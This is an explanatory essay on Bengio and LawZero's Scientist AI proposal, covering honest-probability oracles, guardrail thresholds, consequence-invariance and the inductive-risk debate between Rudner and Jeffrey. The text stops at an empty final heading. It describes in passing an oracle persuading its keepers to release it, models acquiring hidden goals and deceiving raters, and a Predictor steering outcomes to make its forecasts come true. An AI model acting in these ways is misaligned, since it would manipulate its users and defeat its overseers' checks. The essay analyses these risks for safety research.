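# Can an AI's probabilities be kept apart from decisions? Scientist AI, honest oracles and the argument from inductive risk

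## What is an honest-probability oracle, and what division of labour does it promise?

An honest-probability oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and answers them with its own probabilities. If someone asks it whether an old bridge will stand for another ten years, it returns a number between 0 and 1, and people decide whether to close the bridge. The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit research organisation he founded.

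The idea addresses a worry about AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Such agents are dangerous because they may develop a drive to change the world to suit their goals. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes the hope that a system that only states its beliefs would never develop that drive. AI developers would also avoid a dispute they cannot settle, over how much risk is worth taking and for what. A system that left those questions alone could serve people on all sides of the dispute.

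### Credences, costs and the point at which to act

In decision theory, a credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is to the person deciding. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the action will lead to that outcome. According to the standard theory, one should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Credences and utilities are separate quantities in this calculation, so it seems possible for a machine to supply the credences and a person to supply the utilities.

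A Bayesian gets credences by starting with a prior, the probabilities of the hypotheses before the data come in, and updating it to a posterior, their probabilities afterwards. Bayes' rule says that a hypothesis's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Suppose we want the probability of frost tonight, and we start with two equally probable hypotheses, that the cloud will hold and that it will clear. Then a satellite picture arrives that is four times as likely if the cloud is going to hold, so the posterior becomes 80% for cloud and 20% for clear sky. If the chance of frost is 2% under cloud and 42% under a clear sky, the probability of frost is the average of the two, weighted by the posterior, which is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.10.

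Scientist AI is meant to do the same calculation over a vast number of theories, using a neural network to approximate a sum that can't be computed exactly. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior whose weights shrink exponentially with the length of a theory's description, so that simpler theories start with higher probabilities.

Outsiders can check a forecaster's record for calibration. About a tenth of the events it gives a 10% probability should happen. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If a valley has frost one night in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every evening is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which nights are more likely to have frost.

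What a user should do with the 10% depends on what mistakes cost. Say the choice is whether to take a precaution. Taking it when the event does not come is a false alarm, with cost *a*. Leaving it when the event does come is a miss, with cost *b*. (Each cost measures how much worse the mistake is than the right choice would have been in the same circumstances, so right choices cost nothing.) If the event has probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and not acting has an expected cost of *pb*. Acting is therefore better when

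(1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the user's cost threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Someone for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability is above 10%, whether the losses are measured in euros or in lives.

Suppose two growers receive the same forecast of a 10% chance of frost, and each can cover the beds for 50 euros of labour. The first has seedlings worth 2,050 euros, and a frost would kill them all. A false alarm costs her 50 euros, and a miss costs her 2,000, the value of the seedlings minus the 50 she would have spent on covering them. Her threshold is therefore 50/2,050, or about 2.4%, so she covers the beds. The second has winter cabbages, to which a frost would do 200 euros of damage. A miss costs him 150 euros and his threshold is 25%, so he leaves the beds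 bare. Both are right, because leaving the beds bare has an expected cost of 200 euros for her and 15 for him, while covering them has an expected cost of 45 for each.

Suppose instead that the forecaster has friends with seedlings and says 30% to be on the safe side. The first grower still covers her beds. The second now covers his too and loses an average of 30 euros a night, because the number he took for a fact about the weather also reflects someone else's costs.

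The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail. In the Scientist AI proposals, the system estimates the probability that an answer or action would cause harm, and the answer or action is withheld if that probability is too high. If people judge releasing something harmful (a miss) to be a thousand times worse than withholding something harmless (a false alarm), the guardrail should withhold anything with a probability of harm above about 0.1%. The factor of a thousand can't be derived from knowledge about the world, however extensive.

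### From boxed oracles to Scientist AI

Proposals to confine an AI to answering questions predate today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and critically reviewed methods of controlling it. They thought it would need controlling because they had in mind a superintelligent system whose goals might be flawed, and because its answers would influence whoever read them. A skilled enough oracle might persuade its keepers to let it out. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* allowed an oracle to be either a tool with nothing like agency or a rational agent whose only permitted act is to answer.

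Bengio's own version began in a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*, which described two neural networks. The first, which he called the AI Scientist, generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability. The second, which corresponds to an oracle, learns from the first to answer questions. He called it the AI Agent because people can use answers to plan and act. He considered the theory generator the safer of the two. The post also contains an early form of the guardrail, which rejects any action whose probability of major harm exceeds a "tiny but human-chosen threshold".

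By February 2025 the two networks had become a single proposal called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a non-agentic system with a world model that generates theories and an "inference machine" that uses them to answer questions. It outputs the probability that an answer is true, or that an event will happen, given a question and its context. They foresaw scientists using it for research, including research on how to build still more capable AI safely, and also foresaw its use as a guardrail around other companies' agents. As a guardrail, it would compute the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms, and the decision to allow the action would depend on "our risk tolerances". The word "our" implies that people supply the values, but the phrase doesn't specify which people.

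LawZero opened in June 2025 to build the system. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, mid-2026) states the design formally. It separates a Predictor from a Scaffold. The Predictor would be trained to approximate the posterior, and it returns probabilities for statements in ordinary language. The Scaffold is the inspectable code around it that determines what to ask and what to release. The guardrail is part of the Scaffold but gets its estimates of harm by querying the same Predictor. The design requires that training never favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have on the world. All this is still a design with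 a mathematical argument behind it. For example, the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for sorting the training text into things people have claimed and things known to be true.

Between the 2025 paper and the 2026 one, Bengio changed his emphasis. In an interview recorded on 16 April 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The host, Rob Wiblin, had thought the core of the plan was that the system was not an agent. Bengio replied that he had focused a lot on non-agentic predictors in his presentations and could have explained the idea better. Companies want agents, and he now intends to give them one. An honest predictor can estimate how probable it is that a given action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and developers can use such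 estimates to build a policy for choosing actions. Even the guardrail, he said, makes "an agentic choice" when it releases one answer and blocks another.

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in a technical sense, for outputs that are calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The prior, the class of models and the data determine such an output, and no utility function over its effects influences it. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are thin, the prior is bad or there is too little computation. In the interview, Bengio compares it to a good climate model, whose output is the same whether or not it leads people to do something stupid.

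This change of emphasis also moves the line between probabilities and decisions. A simple oracle gives probabilities and leaves the decisions to its users, so the grower reads the forecast and decides about her own beds. In the full Scientist AI, the line falls inside the machine, between the Predictor and the Scaffold. People still supply the values, but when the guardrail makes the decision, they have supplied them beforehand and for everyone, as a threshold written into code. Bengio accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that the threshold is "a normative choice" for society to make, depending on the kind of harm.

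### The two claims behind the division

Engineering details aside, the proposal works only if two claims are true. The first, independence, is that the reported number does not depend on anyone's stakes, whether the user's, the developer's or the system's own. The second, sufficiency, is that the number is all users need to apply their own values.

Independence requires more than honesty as the 2026 paper defines it. That definition keeps the effects of an answer from influencing the answer once the prior, the models and the data are in place, but it doesn't cover how people choose them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and list among their assumptions that the prior and the dataset should act as "purely epistemic inputs", meaning that only considerations of truth and evidence should shape them. The philosophers Richard Rudner and Richard Jeffrey disputed in the 1950s whether anyone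 can weigh evidence that way, and the dispute continues. The frost example could not settle it, because it stipulated that the two theories of the sky were equally probable at the start, whereas in a real case someone has to choose the prior.

The probability was sufficient for the growers because their case was easy. The question was precise, each grower could estimate the loss from either mistake, and covering a bed does not change the weather. If they had asked for the probability of "serious damage", the answer would have depended on someone's judgement of what counts as serious. It may also matter how the 10% was reached. A grower who must decide now should do the same thing whether the figure comes from forty years of records or a hasty guess, but one who could wait an hour for a better forecast has more reason to wait if it is a guess. Bengio seems to accept that a single number may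 not be enough, since he told 80,000 Hours that the system would produce a confidence interval around its probabilities, as an estimate of how far to trust them.

Either claim can fail while the other holds. The forecaster with the friends violates independence, but if all his readers knew that he triples small probabilities, they could divide by three and recover his original estimates. A neutral probability of the wrong event satisfies independence but doesn't give the user what she needs.

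Both claims are separate from the claim that the system will have no hidden goals, which much of the writing about Scientist AI discusses. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains how he thinks present models acquire such goals. They first learn to imitate text by people who were themselves pursuing goals. Then reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, strengthens whatever human raters approve of, and raters can fall for flattery or deception. To address this danger, the 2026 paper argues mathematically that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way across many answers. LawZero's accompanying statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says that the argument covers only the risk of hidden goals, and not deliberate misuse or one-off honest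 mistakes.

A hidden goal would defeat independence, because the system could then distort its probabilities to serve that goal. But ruling out hidden goals does not establish independence. An engineer who fears being blamed for a missed flood can build a spreadsheet that overstates the chance of floods, even though the spreadsheet has no goals. Ruling out hidden goals does not establish sufficiency either, because a system without them can give an honest probability for a question that does not match what the user cares about. LawZero's safety argument could therefore be sound and both claims could still be false.

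## How does Scientist AI keep consequences out of its probabilities?

The 2026 design tries to make the AI's probabilities independent of their consequences mostly through training. Developers would rewrite the training text, train the Predictor on it with the help of a second network that suggests explanations, and put the trained Predictor behind code that controls what is released. LawZero's *Research* page still described the system as under construction in late November 2026. Bengio said that month, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals to show sooner that a different way of training can produce systems that don't cheat to earn their rewards.

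### Separating claims from facts

People write to persuade and deceive as well as to inform. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, warns that a network trained directly on what people write learns how they pursue goals through language and also learns to repeat confident falsehoods.

Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the text before training, a step they call epistemic contextualization. Every record becomes either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act reports what a particular source said, where and when. If there is doubt, the record becomes a communication act.

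For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes the true statement that the society's FAQ said so in 2025. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that if the internet filled up with such claims, the Predictor would learn more about the people who make them, without necessarily assigning the claims a high probability. Greetings, expressions of taste and moral claims get the same treatment. It is a fact that someone called torture wrong, whether or not moral facts exist. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system will converge on the moral truth, if there is one.

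The boundary between communication acts and factual statements is not obvious. In a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) classed the claims in scientific papers as communication acts, along with tweets. But LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. Someone has to decide how well established a finding must be before it counts as a fact.

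### Training the Predictor

In an example from LawZero, someone asks whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor might return 0.05. Developers would start with random weights, not an existing language model, and adjust them to reduce a loss, a measure of error that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. The posterior depends on the prior and on one fixed dataset. Later observations of what happened after the system's answers can go into a larger dataset for a new training run, but they can't affect the current one.

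Most of the records only report what people said, so the Predictor also needs a way to learn whether those claims are true. For this, a second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. Whenever a source claims *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among these statements. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the statements account for the data.

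Suppose a seed merchant claims on his website that a new cabbage survives ten degrees of frost, and we start with a 30% probability that the claim is true. He would make it with probability 90% if it were true, and still with probability 60% if it were false, because he has seed to sell. By Bayes' rule, his claim raises the probability only to 39%. A growers' club then reports the same result from its own trial, which it would do with probability 80% if the claim were true and 10% if it were false. Assuming the club didn't copy the merchant, the probability rises to 84%. The cabbage's hardiness helps explain both reports, including the club's, which the merchant's wish to sell seed doesn't explain.

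Bengio and colleagues expect this to happen on a large scale, because one fact can explain what many unconnected sources say. They call this an assumption and suggest ways to test it. They also assume that a hidden statement keeps the meaning its words have in ordinary language. When someone asked Bengio after his talk which part of the programme might be hardest, he picked this second assumption. He had arguments that the meaning shouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule out that it would.

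After training, the Explainer can also draw several sets of hidden statements for a given question, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over them. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be neutral, because the neutral part of the system checks its output. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, averaging over any set of hidden statements would give the same final answer, so this could work. Real networks are not perfectly consistent, so the choice of statements can make some difference.

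### Releasing or withholding an answer

The Predictor always gives a number, and the Scaffold controls whether anyone sees it. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor's answer is 55%. The Scaffold then checks how probable some designated harm would be if the user received this answer and if the user received none. LawZero supposes that the probability of harm with the answer is 30%. That is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction".

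Bengio and colleagues compare the two figures by their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the harm had a probability of 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the log-odds would rise by about 3.7. The Guardrail withholds an answer if the rise in log-odds reaches the release threshold α. Bengio and colleagues assume here that withholding an answer is safe, and they leave cases where it is dangerous for separate analysis.

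So the full system takes consequences into account by design. The Scaffold can call on an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to check the agent's proposals, in which case the whole system acts as an agent. But the criteria for releasing an answer or allowing an action are written in code that people can inspect and are not used in training the Predictor.

### Honest answers can be wrong

Bengio and colleagues count an answer as honest if it matches the exact posterior, even if it is wrong about the world. For example, if every thermometer in the dataset hung in a sheltered courtyard, and nothing in the records indicated this, an honest Predictor would understate the risk of frost in open fields.

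They worry most about unjustified confidence. The Predictor fails one version of their test if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask, and most of the difficulty lies in justifying that assumption. Even if the assumption holds, the Predictor could be badly overconfident on a rare kind of question.

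The system could also fail to report something it has worked out. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting a model to report everything it has represented internally "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The design only partly solves this problem, since the network may never put some of what it represents into words. In his talk, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough for safety, because people should not take an action if the system can't confidently rate it as harmless.

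### Relabelling the future

To illustrate the danger of steering, LawZero describes a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. A forecaster that influences events can improve its record in a similar way, and training would encourage this if developers rewarded forecasts for coming true after release.

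The ban on rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its answers is meant to prevent this. It rules out both learning from live interaction and choosing between saved versions of the network by how well they did after release. Bengio added that even without live interaction, a system could learn to anticipate how a slanted answer would change the world and make its later predictions easier, so training must not reward that either. The Predictor may still answer questions about the effects of its own answers, as the Guardrail requires.

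Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, which they call consequence-invariance. Consider all possible histories of the world, each with its past and its future. A relabelling, written σ, matches these histories one to one with each other, leaves the past as it was, and doesn't change the prior probability of any event. A simple example is to exchange heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year. For any Predictor *Q*, let σ*Q* be the Predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer the relabelled question. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

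loss(σ*Q*) = loss(*Q*), and the chance of an update from σ*Q* to σ*Q*′ = the chance of an update from *Q* to *Q*′.

To see why this excludes a reward for steering, suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but the loss ranks the first higher because its answers make heads more likely. If we exchange heads and tails, the first Predictor's counterpart makes tails more likely, so a loss that rewards heads would have to rank it below the second's counterpart. But an invariant loss gives each Predictor the same score as its counterpart, so the ranking can't reverse.

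The paper's main example is a random walk. A counter starts at 0 and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each move, the Predictor outputs a probability that the counter will go right. Any output between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability.

Checking calibration would not reveal that a Predictor was steering the counter, because every announcement in that range is correct. For example, the Predictor could pull the counter towards +5 by announcing 75% whenever the counter was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Starting from 0, the counter would reach +5 in ten moves on average.

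Consequence-invariance rules this out. The relevant relabelling is a mirror that reverses every future random bit and every announced probability, so that right becomes left. Each future has the same prior probability as its mirror image. Let *b*(*z*) be the announced probability of a move to the right from position *z*, minus one half. An invariant Predictor has to satisfy

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

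If an invariant Predictor gives 75% at −3, it must give 25% at +3 and exactly 50% at 0. Steering towards +5 would require 75% at all three positions, so it cannot do this.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits to the example. First, the mirror symmetry doesn't prevent steering towards 0, the centre. A Predictor that announces 75% when the counter is left of 0 and 25% when it is right of 0 satisfies the equation and holds the counter near 0. Second, the protection depends on how many relabellings turn the target into a separate, equally probable outcome that the Predictor's questions can also describe. In their second example, the counter moves around a ring from a random starting point. No position on the ring is special, so an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any of them. An equally probable counterpart to a coup is much harder to identify than the mirror image of +5, and Bengio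 and colleagues don't analyse how many such alternatives a realistic catastrophe would have.

The exact posterior always has the property. The posterior probability of *y* given *x* is the prior probability of *x*, *y* and the dataset together, divided by the prior probability of *x* and the dataset together. Relabelling doesn't change the dataset, which belongs to the past, and by definition it doesn't change prior probabilities, so the posterior stays the same.

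Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a Predictor that answers 50% to everything is also invariant. A real network won't be invariant throughout its training, because its early errors will be lopsided, so the requirement applies to the training process and not to every Predictor it passes through. Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is strong and difficult to test from a system's behaviour. They suggest a way to arrange the loss so that questions about future consequences can't influence what the system learns about the past, but they haven't yet shown that this arrangement meets the formal definition.

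### The chance of a dangerous Predictor

Training might still produce something dangerous by accident on the way to the posterior. To limit the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues let the designers choose a harmful event, such as severe mental-health harm to many users of a chatbot. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its Guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. Their main theorem says that, at every step of training,

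probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

We define the two factors by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random. *C*_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof applies these limits to each band and averages over the bands, but it does not show that either factor is small.

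The argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the chatbot example, the Guardrail would have to wrongly approve about 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. Bengio made the same point in his talk with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play has a 10^−200 chance of finding them all.

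A neural network's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. A Predictor that had learned one false generalisation, for example that gradual emotional manipulation is harmless, could make all 10,000 mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, that the 1% is only illustrative, and that the rarity could disappear if the harmful errors barely affected the loss. The number 10^−20,000 is therefore the probability of all the errors occurring if they were independent, not an estimate of *R*_shell.

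They argue that *C*_bad is small because training gives no direct signal towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour these Predictors if they happened to share some feature that training responds to, and the theorem assumes that this effect is limited. Nobody can compute either factor directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band through adversarial search would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

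The argument also assumes, without proof, that the exact posterior would be safe behind the Guardrail. It might not be, because thousands of answers could together raise the risk too much even if each raised it by an acceptable amount. If so, Predictors close to the posterior would presumably be dangerous too, *R*_shell would be close to 1, and the theorem would not be reassuring. A simpler result in the paper does not need the premise about *C*_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is, but this result does not cover the Predictors produced earlier in training.

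LawZero presents the theorem as evidence that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, since coordinated deception would make the Predictor less accurate. This is a fair reading if dangerous errors increase the loss substantially. The training objective therefore has to give some weight to questions about harm.

Besides misuse, Bengio and colleagues' argument leaves out hostile queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, interactions between several Predictors, and the possibility that someone has engineered the prior or the dataset to produce a harmful posterior. Their claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and they don't try to answer whether the designers have chosen the right harmful event. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

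### Why no reward for steering is not enough

If developers can meet these requirements, they will have achieved an important part of independence, because training would never reward the Predictor for pleasing a user, protecting itself or bringing about any other outcome. LawZero concludes that the method produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either, because the Predictor can predict whether an action breaks a moral principle without caring about it.

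An AI that never receives feedback about what its answers do in the world can still reflect value judgements. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier has a preference if its designer artificially gives one class double weight. In a simple case, doubling the weight on frost would raise a forecast from 10% to 18%. The 2026 design excludes this distortion because its loss has to lead to the posterior, but the posterior depends on a prior that people choose.

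Fornasiere and colleagues want a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure that AI can handle the responsibility that comes with having interests. They don't recommend complete disinterest to human scientists. They cite the philosopher Helen Longino, among others, for the view that researchers strengthen objectivity by acknowledging the position they inquire from.

The earlier frost forecast shows how a person's interests could affect probabilities through the prior. It started with cloud and clear sky equally probable and gave a 10% probability of frost. Suppose the designer dreads losing seedlings and starts with a 90% probability of clear sky instead. After the same satellite picture, Bayes' rule gives 69% for clear sky and about 30% for frost. The second grower, whose threshold is 25%, would again cover cabbages that he should have left alone. A Predictor trained towards this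 posterior gets no reward for persuading anyone to cover their beds, and the proof of consequence-invariance still applies, because it works for any prior. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a neutral prior, but proving consequence-invariance doesn't show that the prior is neutral.

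## Does reporting probabilities escape the argument from inductive risk?

Bengio and colleagues assume that only considerations of truth and evidence shape the prior and the dataset. Many philosophers of science would reject that assumption, because they think moral judgements are part of weighing evidence. Their main reason is the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence, together with the consequences of that error. An oracle that only reports probabilities seems to avoid the argument, since it never accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

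### Rudner's argument

The best-known version of the argument is in Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist makes value judgements. He therefore did not rely on the fact that scientists choose which problems to study, or that they have ordinary human biases. A defender of neutral science can reply that the choice of problem comes before the research, and that a perfect scientist would not let biases affect the results.

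His first premise is that scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses. His second is that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. His third is that the strength of evidence needed depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. It follows that scientists make moral judgements as part of their scientific work.

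Rudner argued that we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Suppose wrongly passing the drug is 9,999 times as bad as wrongly scrapping it, while wrongly passing the buckles is only four times as bad as wrongly scrapping them. To minimize expected harm, we should accept the drug only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 99.99%, but accept the buckles if the probability that they are sound exceeds 80%. If both probabilities were 99%, we should accept the buckles and reject the drug.

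Rudner thought the point applied far beyond factories. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists had to accept that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wondered what probability they had demanded, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements. He concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them.

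His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. Suppose the evidence makes this 99% probable. That may be enough for a veterinarian who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a physician who wants to inoculate a child. Whether a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the choice will be wrong for one of them. Adopting the strictest standard anyone might need doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. The problem is worse for a law of physics, because people will use it in so many different decisions that there is no single answer to how bad a mistake about it would be.

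Jeffrey argued that we can act on the probability of a hypothesis without accepting the hypothesis, even when the outcome is all or nothing. He was replying to the objection that we often have to act as if a hypothesis were certain. A skater will either fall through the ice or not, but stepping onto it is still a bet, with stakes set by nature. If she thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, then she should skate.

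Jeffrey described two ways a scientist can serve both the physician and the veterinarian: give them the same probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each case. Scientist AI does some of both, since the Predictor gives everyone the same probability and the Guardrail makes a separate decision about each answer. But if the developers use one release threshold for all users, they apply one standard of caution to people whose needs differ, which Jeffrey advised against.

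Jeffrey was less confident of his reply than people often suppose. Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that Jeffrey wrote only that we "seem to have been driven to" this view, and that he saw three great difficulties with it. There was no satisfactory theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis. Even with such a theory, it would be very hard to use in practice. And science doesn't look the way the view describes, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities to them.

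Scientist AI would largely remove the last two difficulties. A neural network can attach probabilities to millions of statements, and its output doesn't need to resemble a textbook. The first difficulty remains. Jeffrey mentions in a footnote that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to derive the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence from logic alone. But Carnap's method required a choice between different ways of measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and he called that choice a practical decision. Bengio's suggested prior leaves a similar choice open, because it depends on the length of a theory's description, which varies with the language used.

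### Does stating a probability mean accepting it?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability of a hypothesis is *p* has thereby accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, and that accepting this one also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, thinks this answer leads to an infinite regress. The scientist would have to give a probability to the first probability's being right, then a probability to that one's being right, and so on, unless she accepted something along the way.

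I think Jeffrey has the better argument, because having a credence is different from accepting a claim about it. The skater who is 80% confident in the ice hasn't first judged the evidence sufficient to accept that 80% is the right number. People can also act on a probability they doubt. Suppose the first grower thinks the right probability of frost is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. Her expected costs tonight are the same as if she were sure it was 10%, because 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10, so she can use the average without deciding which figure is right.

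The philosopher Tobias Henschen, who argued in 2021 that critics had not refuted Jeffrey, adds that the regress is short in practice. In an animal experiment, for example, confidence in the result depends on the statistical assumptions, and confidence in those depends on how well the researchers designed the experiment and diagnosed the animals. The researchers can stop there and give a rough probability that they did both well.

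The same answer applies to a neural network. It outputs 0.10 because of its weights and its input, without first judging that the evidence for 0.10 is good enough. So the Predictor does not need to accept anything to report a probability.

Its developers do, however. At some point they have to stop training and decide that the network is good enough to use. Sterkenburg identifies this step, when people evaluate a trained model on test data, as a natural place to apply the argument from inductive risk. He discusses the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's example of a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. We would accept more errors from the program if it switched on the lights in an office than if it helped a self-driving car avoid pedestrians. Rudner made the same point about hypotheses with his contrast between the drug and the buckles.

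Reporting probabilities instead of classifications does not remove this decision. A Predictor that reports a 0.5% probability of frost when the posterior probability is 9% can still pass Bengio and colleagues' test for unjustified confidence, because the posterior is below the test's 10% limit. The second grower leaves his cabbages uncovered either way. But the first grower, whose threshold is 2.4%, leaves her seedlings uncovered because of the error. Covering them would cost 50 euros, while leaving them uncovered has an expected cost of about 185 euros. The developers could use a stricter test, but how strict it should be depends on whom they want to protect.

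The developers could follow Jeffrey's advice and publish a probability that the network is accurate enough, without accepting that it is. They would still have to release the network or keep training it, and Jeffrey never denied that actions like these depend on values. But in his example, the physician acts after the scientist has finished, and can apply her own values to the scientist's probability. The developers act before any user receives a probability, and users can't undo the developers' decision.

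This is a weaker failure of independence than that of the forecaster with the friends, who pushed every forecast in the same direction. When developers stop training early, their values allow larger errors in the probability, but don't necessarily make frost seem more or less likely than it is.

### Values in the evidence

Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how philosophers responded to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s by separating the discovery of hypotheses from their justification. They allowed values to play a part in discovery, but held that justification should depend on reason and evidence alone. In her 2000 paper, Douglas objected that scientists also take inductive risks during justification, well before they accept or reject the final hypothesis.

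Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products, cause cancer in rats. Researchers choose a level of statistical significance. Pathologists decide which slides of liver tissue show malignant tumours, and some slides are borderline. Then someone has to choose between a model in which small doses are harmless and one in which every dose carries some risk. An error in one direction leads to too much regulation, and an error in the other endangers public health.

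How pathologists read a few borderline slides can change a study's result. Suppose one pathologist finds malignant tumours in 25 of 100 exposed rats and 15 of 100 unexposed rats. If dioxins had no effect, a difference at least this large in this direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A more lenient pathologist calls five borderline slides from exposed rats benign. That leaves 20 exposed rats with malignant tumours, and the probability rises to about 18%. Under the common 5% standard, only the first pathologist's readings count as evidence that dioxins cause cancer.

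Henschen answers that all these risks contribute to the uncertainty of the final hypothesis, so scientists can include them when they report that uncertainty. If they can't say exactly how often a pathologist is wrong, they can calculate the result twice, once with all the borderline slides counted as malignant and once with none. A Bayesian can give each dose model a probability and average over the two.

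A further answer is that Scientist AI's Predictor can correct for the effect of pathologists' values on their diagnoses. Its developers would record a doubtful diagnosis as a communication act by the pathologist, and the Predictor could then learn how lenient that pathologist is. Suppose half of all borderline slides are malignant. A strict pathologist labels as benign 5% of the malignant slides and 70% of the benign ones. A lenient pathologist labels as benign 40% of the malignant slides and 95% of the benign ones. By Bayes' rule, a slide that the strict pathologist calls benign has about a 7% chance of being malignant, while one that the lenient pathologist calls benign has about a 30% chance.

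This is a good answer to much of Douglas's argument, but it works only if the records contain enough information to make the correction. Sterkenburg reports another of Johnson's examples, in which a sleeping drug was approved after trials that ignored differences between male and female metabolism, and women took doses that were too high. If nobody studied how women metabolise the drug, adjusting for the researchers' habits can't supply the missing measurements. An ideal Predictor would be very uncertain about the right dose for women, if its theories allowed for a difference. The developers also accept a hypothesis, in Rudner's sense, whenever they enter a record as a fact.

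### From credences to public statements

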